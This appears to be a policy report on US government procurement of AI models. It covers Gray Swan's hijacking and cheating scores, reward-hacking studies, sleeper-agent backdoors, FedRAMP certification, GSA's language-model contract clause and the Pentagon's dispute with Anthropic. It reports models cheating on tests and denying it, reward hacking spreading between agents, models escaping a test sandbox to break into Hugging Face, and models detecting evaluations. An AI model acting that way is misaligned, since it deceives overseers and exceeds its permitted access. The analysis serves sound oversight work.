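The models rank differently in Gray Swan's hijacking test than they do on the cheating scores. Over 15 attacks, the chance of hijacking was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, made by the American company Nvidia. This test would matter most to an agency that processes letters from strangers. The cheating scores would place OpenAI's models above Google's, but they don't measure how either company's models handle a malicious letter.

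Kimi and Nemotron are both open-weight models, and openness may explain more of the hijacking gap than nationality does. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst overall, although the two models that cheated most were closed. In a separate study, the cloud company Ubicloud found that two Chinese open models and one from Nvidia all did worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Their final answers often looked safe while their visible reasoning contained the secret or forbidden material, which matters if an agency stores the reasoning or shows it to users. Both comparisons covered too few models to separate the effect of openness from other differences, such as how much the developer spent on safety training.

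Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment but keeps the test questions secret, so outsiders can check its arithmetic but cannot repeat the test exactly.

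Other testers have found cheating in leading models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar behaviour by GLM-5.3, the Chinese model, in tests by the security firm Irregular.

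### From test scenarios to ordinary work

Gray Swan builds scenarios in which an agent has an opportunity to cheat. Many office tasks may offer none, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% does not show how often it would cheat in ordinary work. Suppose that only 1% of a benefits office's next 10,000 letters offered an opportunity to cheat, and that the models cheated on those letters as often as they did in the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 63 letters, rather than 6,280, and GPT-6.2 Astra on about one, a difference that would still matter.

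The second assumption may be wrong too, because small changes in the setting can alter how often a model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents who knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agency that tested one agent alone and then deployed a team could badly underestimate how often the agents would cheat.

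Testers also disagree about what counts as cheating and can miss it. They usually rely on human readers or another AI model, and both make mistakes (Efroni, 2026). In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni instead plants known shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This measures how often agents use the planted shortcuts more reliably, but does not show how often they find others.

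*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents and classifies 217 as reward hacking. Nobody verified the incidents, and the collection cannot show how often they happen because it does not record how many tasks went well. A trial on the agency's own past letters would give a better estimate.

### Behaviour that a test may not reveal

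The House committees make a serious argument when they warn about behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss. If a developer trained a model to misbehave only in response to a rare signal, a tester could try millions of inputs without finding it. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers built models with hidden behaviours of this kind and found that standard safety training did not remove them.

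Detection has improved somewhat. The Anthropic researchers later found that they could use a model's internal activity to tell when their own test models were about to misbehave, but they had built the hidden behaviour themselves and so knew it was there. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for signs of hidden triggers in open-weight models without knowing the trigger beforehand. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it might miss a model that writes subtly flawed code.

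Hidden objectives are much easier to find with access to a model's weights or training data. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams to examine. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A buyer can scan the weights of a downloaded Chinese model, but can scan those of a closed American model only if the developer agrees. It would rarely get the training data for either. A rogue employee or an outside attacker could also tamper with an American model, so American buyers have reason to ask their domestic suppliers for access to weights and training data.

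Models may also recognise a test without any hidden trigger. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they treated the situation as a safety test. According to a newspaper report that MEXC relayed, Kimi K2.6 did so 60% of the time, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning, not better behaviour. If they are right, test results could become less trustworthy as models get better at reasoning.

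Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar problem for the whole industry. Developers publish results from tests of whether a model follows its intended goals, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass. Cotra argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A good score on existing tests cannot rule out such an attempt by a model from any country.

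### Risks that depend on origin

The developer's country matters most for online services such as DeepSeek's own, because legal compulsion and access to data are risks mainly while the developer runs or updates the product. A model's hijacking score does not affect either risk.

A hidden trigger would remain even in a local copy of a model, and a hostile government has a motive to plant one. Officials have to weigh the small or unknown probability of a trigger against the damage it could do. Even a small chance may justify excluding a model from software that controls a power grid, while the same chance may be acceptable in a tool that drafts letters for a caseworker to check.

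Whether a model censors its answers also depends partly on its origin, since Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models to do so. But a buyer can test for censorship directly, and another company can try to remove it with further training.

Country of origin poorly predicts whether a model will cheat or be hijacked, at least among the models that CAISI and Gray Swan tested. An agency that excludes Chinese models from sensitive work would still need to set a minimum test score for American ones.

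## What US security authorization and approved lists test

FedRAMP, the federal cloud security programme, runs the most important list from which US agencies buy AI. It examines how well a supplier protects government data. Other lists offer agencies discounts or ready-made access to models. None of the main lists sets a minimum score for cheating or hijacking, so a model that cheats in half its tests could still qualify.

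### How a cloud service gets certified

A supplier on FedRAMP's older route, called Rev5, starts with a list of NIST security controls, which are specific safeguards such as limiting failed login attempts. Services that handle more sensitive data need more controls. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* counts 156 at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high in the 2023 version.

The supplier documents how it meets each control and hires an independent assessor to check. An agency that wants the service acts as sponsor, reviews the evidence and signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP then adds the service to its public Marketplace, and other agencies can reuse the evidence. FedRAMP now describes this route as a "point-in-time assessment" based mainly on paperwork.

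In its 2026 rules, FedRAMP calls its own approval a "certification". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the new word avoids confusion with the authorization to operate, which each agency still has to sign. The low, moderate and high levels became Classes B, C and D, and FedRAMP added an entry level, Class A.

After certification, the supplier must keep reporting on its security and undergo an independent assessment every year. FedRAMP also tests whether it can reach suppliers in an emergency. In July 2026 it emailed their security contacts. FedRAMP reported that 652 services, or 99%, had replied and that it was preparing to revoke the certification of the other ten.

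### The 20x route and priority for AI

FedRAMP announced a faster route called 20x in March 2025. A supplier shows that it meets a shorter list of Key Security Indicators, largely through continuous automated checks, instead of describing hundreds of controls. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks per indicator and a record of six months' results, which a new service can build up after certification. A recognised assessor must have examined the service within the previous three months. Class A suppliers can instead rely largely on a recent commercial security audit.

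A 20x supplier does not need an agency sponsor, which removes a serious obstacle for companies new to government. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), Class A applications opened to all suppliers on 3 August 2026, and Classes B and C followed on 31 August. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027.

A year earlier, on 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) had begun prioritising conversational AI for everyday use by federal staff. To qualify, a supplier had to protect customers' data, offer business features such as single sign-on, sell through GSA's schedule, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. None of the criteria concerned the model's behaviour.

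OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product to receive priority, in September 2025. FedRAMP lists its certification date as 9 January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached the moderate level. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that, in early November, ChatGPT held a pilot Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B one. It also reports that the AI search company Perplexity had just received the first Class C certification under the full 20x rules, and that Anthropic had begun the process.

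The pilot certifications may rest on uneven testing. FedRAMP (2026) acknowledged in its review of the moderate-level pilot that assessors had been unsure how deeply or broadly to test.

### OneGov, USAi and GenAI.mil

A certified supplier still needs a contract. A company has to satisfy GSA about its business, prices and contract terms to get on the agency's schedule. Government Executive (2025) reported that GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the schedule in August 2025. GSA also negotiates government-wide discounts through a programme called OneGov. Its price list from late 2026 includes five AI suppliers.

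| Product | Price to federal agencies | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

Claude is on the list even though GSA had dropped Anthropic in February 2026.

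The same price list includes USAi, GSA's platform for trying and comparing models. It opened in August 2025 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) compared using the platform to a test drive before a purchase. A benefits agency could compare several models there on its own letters, and the results would be better evidence than a security certificate of whether a model suits its purpose. But the agency can also buy a model from the schedule without trying it first.

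The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 so that military and civilian staff could use commercial models for unclassified work. Gemini was the first model available. Later that month the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's models, and in February 2026 it announced that it would add ChatGPT. Suppliers needed a Pentagon security approval for handling sensitive unclassified information. Like FedRAMP's approval, it concerns data protection.

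### Whether nominal prices increased use

GSA (2025) announced OpenAI's first OneGov deal, at $1 per agency, on 6 August 2025. Twelve days later, FedRAMP published its priority criteria, which included a place on GSA's schedule and demand from agencies. Such a low price makes demand easier to show, so the discount may have helped suppliers get security authorization sooner as well as win customers.

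The published figures do not show how much the discounts increased use. GSA said OneGov's AI deals had saved $1.4 billion on tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. That is roughly the entire civilian and active-duty military workforce, so the figure is probably the number of people who could use the tools, not the number who did. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this.

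Price was also only one of several changes. The White House was pressing agencies to adopt AI, and 20x was making approval faster. GenAI.mil drew more than a million users in about two months at no charge to them, but Pentagon leaders had also told staff to use it. Low prices probably helped, but it is uncertain how much. The new OpenAI deal, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, may provide better evidence because agencies pay according to how much they use. If use falls sharply, the $1 price mattered a great deal. If use holds up, agencies may value the tool, or may have built too much of their work around it to stop.

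### What ChatGPT's certification covers

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the certified version of ChatGPT includes chat, every flagship GPT model in the company's commercial API, the coding agent Codex, and automated tasks. The table compares FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) with questions a buyer might ask about the model. OpenAI qualified under an earlier pilot version of the indicators, so the details of its assessment may differ.

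| Subject | Examined? | What the indicators require or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Yes | Users and devices can reach only what they need, and logins resist phishing |
| Encryption | Yes | The supplier encrypts information or protects it in another way |
| Logging | Yes | The supplier keeps tamper-resistant records of activity and reviews them |
| Incident response | Yes | The supplier reviews its procedures and learns from past incidents |
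| Deception | No | No test of whether the model lies about its work |
| Harmful compliance | No | No measure of how often the model obeys dangerous requests |
| Behaviour as an agent | Only indirectly | Limits on access and network traffic can contain an agent, but nobody has to test whether it cheats or follows hidden instructions |
| Change after a model update | Partly | The supplier must log and test changes to the service, with no required test of the new model's behaviour |

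The security checks matter for AI too. FedRAMP requires protections such as encryption even at Class A, and a leak of a claimant's medical history does the same harm whether or not the model writes accurate letters. The certified version of ChatGPT also searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. That gives an agent fewer ways to send data out, although a stored page could still contain a malicious instruction.

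### When the supplier adds a model

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) treats adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, as long as no new service gains access to federal data. The supplier can make the change without permission, but must tell its customers within ten business days after finishing the change and describe any new risks it has identified. Suppliers can follow this rule now, and existing certificate holders must follow it from 1 January 2027.

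A new AI feature that uses federal data differently, such as by training on it, is a "transformative" change. The supplier must give at least 30 business days' notice and should have an assessor review any security decisions that need human judgement. Because this stricter rule depends on how the data is used, a supplier with Gemini 4 Neon in its certified service could add Gemini 3.8 Flash as an adaptive change, and an agency might find out after its staff had started using it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests.

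OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through the certified service by early August 2026. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that one of them had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (SC Media, 2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test.

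FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded by warning that companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government. Faster repairs would help protect agencies from such an attack but would not make the model less likely to attempt one.

### AI-specific controls

In a draft framework for emerging technologies, FedRAMP said it might also require AI suppliers to provide performance figures or policies on responsible use. Its changelog shows that it removed the framework's page in January 2025, citing President Trump's order rescinding earlier executive orders.

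In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" for AI, which adapt its ordinary security controls to particular uses. The proposal covered generative AI, single agents and groups of agents. Such overlays could reduce hijacking, protect a model's weights from theft and restrict what an agent may do. They would do less to stop a model from lying to its user or readily answering a dangerous question, because neither requires a security breach. FedRAMP's 2026 indicators still refer to the ordinary controls and do not require the overlays.

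### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

FedRAMP can also miss serious failures in cloud security, the field it covers. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, which federal agencies used under a FedRAMP authorization. They got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

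The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion and published its findings in 2024. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired by 2021. Microsoft could not establish how they got the key. A separate flaw let the hackers use it to forge logins for government and business accounts. The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed an inadequate security culture at Microsoft.

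Ordinary federal controls already covered key management, so a missing rule was not why the authorization failed. An assessor who concentrated on the government service might have had little reason to examine an old consumer key. The 20x indicators require keys to be replaced automatically and regularly, which is an improvement if the checks cover every key that could give access to the service.

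The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert. Customers of the same service who lacked those logs could not have detected it this way. The board recommended special reviews of authorized services after very serious incidents. A comparable rule for AI could require a new review when a certified model attacks someone else's network.

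Reviewers also do not always get the evidence they need before approving a product. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a different Microsoft cloud product although the company had never fully explained how it protected sensitive data. The reviewers said they could not vouch for the product's security.

### Who should test behaviour

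Criticising FedRAMP for not measuring deception may be unfair, since its purpose is to secure cloud services. In its draft framework, FedRAMP said that it helps agencies protect data, while agencies evaluate products using "a far broader set of criteria". Cloud assessors may also have no particular skill in judging language models, and requiring them to do so could produce more paperwork without better evidence.

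This is a good defence of FedRAMP, but it leaves the testing to agencies, and most of them lack the expertise. Since April 2025, White House policy has required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. A system is high-impact if, for example, its output largely decides whether someone receives a benefit. A tool that only drafts letters for a caseworker to check might not qualify.

FedRAMP's rules may also discourage an agency from asking for more. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview from May, said agencies must not add security requirements for a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". Asking how accurately a model summarises a claim would probably not count as a security requirement, but asking for a hijacking test might, because hijacking is a security problem. If it did, the purchasing team would need senior approval to request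 the test.

Agencies could share the work of testing models, just as they already share security evidence. CAISI or one well-equipped agency could test each new model, and FedRAMP could attach the results to the Marketplace listing without judging them. The benefits agency would then see a model's hijacking rate next to its security certificate and could decide whether to let the model open claimants' letters.

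## The US federal contract clause for language models

FedRAMP leaves agencies to judge how a model behaves, and they control that behaviour mainly through their contracts. In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause for buying language models, numbered 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation. The first published draft would have barred foreign AI from the contracts it covered and stopped suppliers from enforcing their own limits on use. GSA dropped or softened much of this after two rounds of comments. The final clause gives the government the right to be notified of weakened safeguards, to test a model and to suspend it.

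### Three versions in seven months

According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and gave suppliers two weeks to comment. It later extended the deadline to 3 April. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI, including tools that a contractor merely used while doing its work.

GSA published the second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This draft limited the clause to language models and renamed it "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The new name is more accurate, because much of the clause protects government data. For example, when a contract ends, the supplier must delete the agency's data and any model weights it fine-tuned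 for the agency (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers).

GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. According to Will, the clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes a formal rule, which would require another round of public comment.

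The final clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or a document tool in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It normally does not apply if only the contractor's staff use the model. GSA had received complaints about the scope of the June draft, including the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

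| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Only "American AI Systems" | Maximise use of US-controlled models | Terms on origin and foreign control, relaxed for fully open models |
| Political neutrality | Two "unbiased AI principles" | Principles remain | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
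| Cost of removing a failed system | Supplier pays, with no cap | Supplier pays, up to a cap | Supplier pays up to 25% of the order |
| Other companies covered | Any that provide, operate or license the AI | Those with certain roles, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors that handle government data |

### "American AI Systems"

The March draft prohibited any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, it would have excluded an American product that contained one open-source component from France. The draft defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", which might also have excluded Gemini, because Google develops it partly in London.

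The rule went further than existing federal policy. A statute exempts commercial information technology from the Buy American Act, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office, stated only a general policy of maximising the use of American AI.

In June GSA moved closer to that memo and asked contractors to maximise their use of US-controlled models, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes tests for US control and for whether a foreign government could compel the company. The government gave similar reasons for excluding Kaspersky. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) welcomed the change as a shift towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

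The final clause still contains terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. In all three versions, these terms give no advantage to a developer that has tested its model.

### Fully open and open-weight models

A main contractor must normally pass the clause on to its subcontractors. The final text lets the contractor leave out the terms on origin and foreign control for open-source components and for fully open models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets anyone can inspect. An open-weight model does not qualify because its training code and data are not public.

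If a subcontractor hosts a chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model from China, the main contractor must include the foreign-control terms in the subcontract. If the subcontractor instead uses Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in 2025 along with its code and training data, the main contractor can probably leave those terms out.

The difference probably exists because outsiders can investigate a fully open model much more thoroughly. For instance, they could search its training data for planted examples or repeat part of the training to see whether a hidden behaviour returns.

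The clause is still a provenance rule, with an exception for fully open models. Full openness makes independent evaluation possible, but the exception doesn't require it, so a fully open model qualifies even if nobody has examined it. A model with only open weights doesn't qualify, even if its developer has paid for many independent evaluations. The exception will also help few suppliers, because most leading open models are released without their training data. Publishing that data can expose a developer to copyright claims and help its competitors.

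Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to remove the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. GSA relaxed the rules for those components but kept them for open-weight models, which American companies use far more than fully open ones.

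### Who has to comply, and who pays

In March GSA proposed to make the main contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly supplied the AI, even one that had no contract with the government. The June draft would assign duties by role to developers, operators and others throughout the supply chain. PSC called this unworkable for open-weight developers, who may never learn that a federal contractor has downloaded their model. ACT asked GSA to exempt such developers if they do not host the service (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026). Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

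GSA largely accepted this argument. The final clause requires contractors to pass its terms down only to subcontractors that process, transmit or handle government data. It therefore covers OpenAI when a contractor sends an agency's letters to OpenAI's servers, but not Nvidia when a contractor runs Nvidia's open weights on the contractor's own computers.

The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. To prove compliance, it provides its subcontracts, due diligence records and signed statements from the subcontractors. Such statements can be unreliable when nobody checks them, as MORSECORP's inflated cybersecurity score showed. The contractor must also report material violations within 72 hours, but it can report only those it discovers.

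Under the March draft, suppliers would have owed decommissioning costs (the expense of taking the system out of service) only for a breach of the "unbiased AI principles", which cover truthfulness and political neutrality. They would not have owed these costs for a model that gave dangerous instructions but was accurate and neutral.

In June, GSA capped the amount a supplier can be billed and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final cap is 25% of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap protects small suppliers from an open-ended bill, but an agency whose staff rely on a failed system could lose much more than that amount.

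### The ban on refusals

The March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much as the Pentagon was demanding in its own contracts. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called this a clear response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

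The draft did not require suppliers to retrain models or change their weights, so refusals trained into a model could remain. The ban would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while the model runs, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements*.

GSA had some reason to want this. A fraud investigator might need a model to analyse a guide to forging medical certificates, and it is hard to see why the supplier should decide whether an official may do that. But if someone stole a caseworker's login and asked the model to write phishing emails to claimants, a filter might be the only safeguard that worked. The draft did not say how a supplier could block the thief without also blocking the investigator.

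The ban also conflicted with another paragraph of the same draft, which required suppliers to report changes that weakened their guardrails. A supplier that removed a filter to comply with the ban might have had to warn the government within seven days. An agency and its supplier could agree to revise the paragraph containing the ban, but not the one on political neutrality.

PSC welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft. Neither Will's report on the final clause nor Zava's mentions a ban on refusals, so GSA has probably dropped it, though neither report confirms this. This matters to any supplier with a usage policy because the final clause overrides conflicting terms of service. If the clause no longer addresses refusals, the supplier's policy on them doesn't conflict with it, and the supplier can keep its filters unless the agency negotiates otherwise.

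### The "woke AI" order

The neutrality terms come from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The first requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The second requires it to be politically neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

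OMB told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Under its memo, agencies ask suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask how the developer trained the model, what standing instructions it gave the model, and how it tested for bias. The supplier writes these documents itself, and the memo sets no minimum score.

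GSA's March draft copied both principles almost word for word but left out the order's exception, which lets a developer build partisan judgments into a model's answers if the user asks for them or can easily see them. The draft prohibited the supplier from intentionally encoding such judgments, so it was unclear whether a model could write a one-sided speech for an official who wanted one.

The final clause drops the list of principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually.

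GSA could not abandon the principles entirely, because the executive order still binds federal agencies. The government can still ask a supplier how it tests for compliance with them. It also reserves the right to check a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she could not define that phrase. She supported testing for bias but worried that officials might label any content they disliked as ideological and reject the supplier.

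Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an administration could also stretch the words "accuracy" and "objectivity" to pressure suppliers, though he considered the final text much less open to abuse than the drafts. A published test would limit that discretion. For instance, an evaluator could ask a model to summarise the same voting record twice, once for a Republican senator and once for a Democrat, and compare the tone. The March draft described no such test and let the government keep its methods secret.

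### Notice of weaker safeguards

The final clause requires a contractor to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less capable. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harmful effects found. The contractor must give notice even if the model keeps the same name.

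GSA's clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to report the change after identifying it, so the notice may arrive long after staff have started using the weakened model. FedRAMP's deadline for reporting a new model runs from the day the supplier finishes adding it. Under GSA's clause, a contractor that does not test its updates may never find a problem to report, while one that tests carefully has to report what it finds, which could lead to a suspension. The clause would work better if it also required a test after every update.

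Agencies get more warning when a supplier replaces a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement when it becomes available.

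Zava gives an example of how this could work. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, giving them 61 days' notice. A contractor that forwarded the notice within a week would leave its agency enough time for a full 30-day trial, if the agency had its tests ready.

### Testing and suspension

The government can run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities on the product as its own staff use it, with the contractor's filters, instructions and connected documents in place. This gives better evidence than testing the developer's model alone, because any of these additions can change the answers. In March GSA said contractors "must" supply the tools for automated testing, but under the final clause they need only make their best efforts to do so.

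The March draft also classified the government's test questions as government data. Suppliers could not use them for training, and agencies did not have to reveal them.

For AI agents, the final clause adds a requirement that the contractor provide a summary of the agent's steps and sources, to the extent that the product performs and records them. An agency could use this summary to discover that an agent had deleted another team's file without mentioning it. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so an agency should not treat it as proof of why the agent acted.

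An agency can suspend use "at any time", so it can act on a suspicion before it has finished testing, which is useful if a model may be leaking claimants' records. But the supplier no longer has a stated way to get the suspension lifted.

The clause allows an agency to test a model but apparently does not require it to. The March text did not require a particular test result, a pass mark or an outside evaluator. It asked suppliers to compare their models' answers regularly with verified facts, but not to send in the scores automatically. Suppliers had to provide "existing commercial documentation" on request, including known limitations and performance figures, so an agency could not use that requirement to demand a new test. Will and Zava, describing the testing terms of the final clause, also report no pass mark or outside evaluator.

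GSA had reasons to avoid a single pass mark. A tool that drafts letters for a caseworker to check needs different limits from an agent that can send payments, and a fixed test might become outdated within months. But without any minimum, the clause depends on agencies to write good tests and decide what results they will accept. Zava warns that an evaluation window is of no use to a buyer without its own test suite.

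### A chatbot that refuses less

Suppose a benefits agency places a $2 million order for a chatbot that helps caseworkers answer claimants' questions. The contractor builds it on a model that another company developed and runs on its own servers. On 3 May that company updates the model without changing its name, and the new version refuses fewer harmful requests.

The contractor keeps a set of 500 harmful requests, such as requests for a forged doctor's letter or another claimant's address. The old version of the chatbot refused 470 of them. On 12 May the contractor runs the set again, and the new version refuses 425. The contractor might not consider the fall in the refusal rate from 94% to 85% "material", but the chatbot now answers 75 of the harmful requests, two and a half times as many as the 30 it answered before.

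If the contractor accepts that the change is material, it must notify the agency by 19 May, 16 days after the update. The developer may have measured the drop before releasing the new version. Because the developer handles government data, the contractor must pass the clause on to it, but the contractor would be wise to add a term requiring the developer to share its test results before each update. Otherwise, the contractor may learn of a drop only from its own tests.

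The agency can suspend the chatbot on the day the notice arrives and run its own tests. It may find that the old version was wrong to refuse some requests that the new one answers. For example, the old version might have refused to help a caseworker reply to a claimant who mentioned suicide, while the new one might give sensible advice. The agency may also find that the chatbot now reveals claimants' addresses, which would justify keeping it switched off. Someone has to read the answers to tell these cases apart, because both reduce the number of refusals.

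The contractor may be unable to go back to the old version if the developer has withdrawn it. The contractor could instead add a filter that blocks requests for personal data and run the 500 requests again. Published accounts of the clause don't specify how many requests the chatbot would have to refuse before the agency lifted the suspension, so the two sides would have to negotiate the number.

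If they could not agree, the agency might struggle to terminate the contract for cause, because the contractor reported the change on time and had never promised a particular refusal rate. The agency could still end the order for its own convenience, as federal contracts normally allow, but it would have to pay for the work done and probably for removing the chatbot. The agency would have a much stronger case for terminating for cause if its order had required the chatbot to refuse at least 450 of 500 secret test requests after every update.

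## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

GSA's March 2026 draft would have stopped suppliers from restricting how civilian agencies use AI. The Pentagon had already made a similar demand of its own suppliers, and Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August 2026, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

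### Two limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In June 2025, the Pentagon and GSA authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. In July, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government did not dispute it.

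Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but had no technical way to enforce them. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed Claude on a classified system, the company could not read users' prompts, change the model or switch it off.

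### The demand for "any lawful use"

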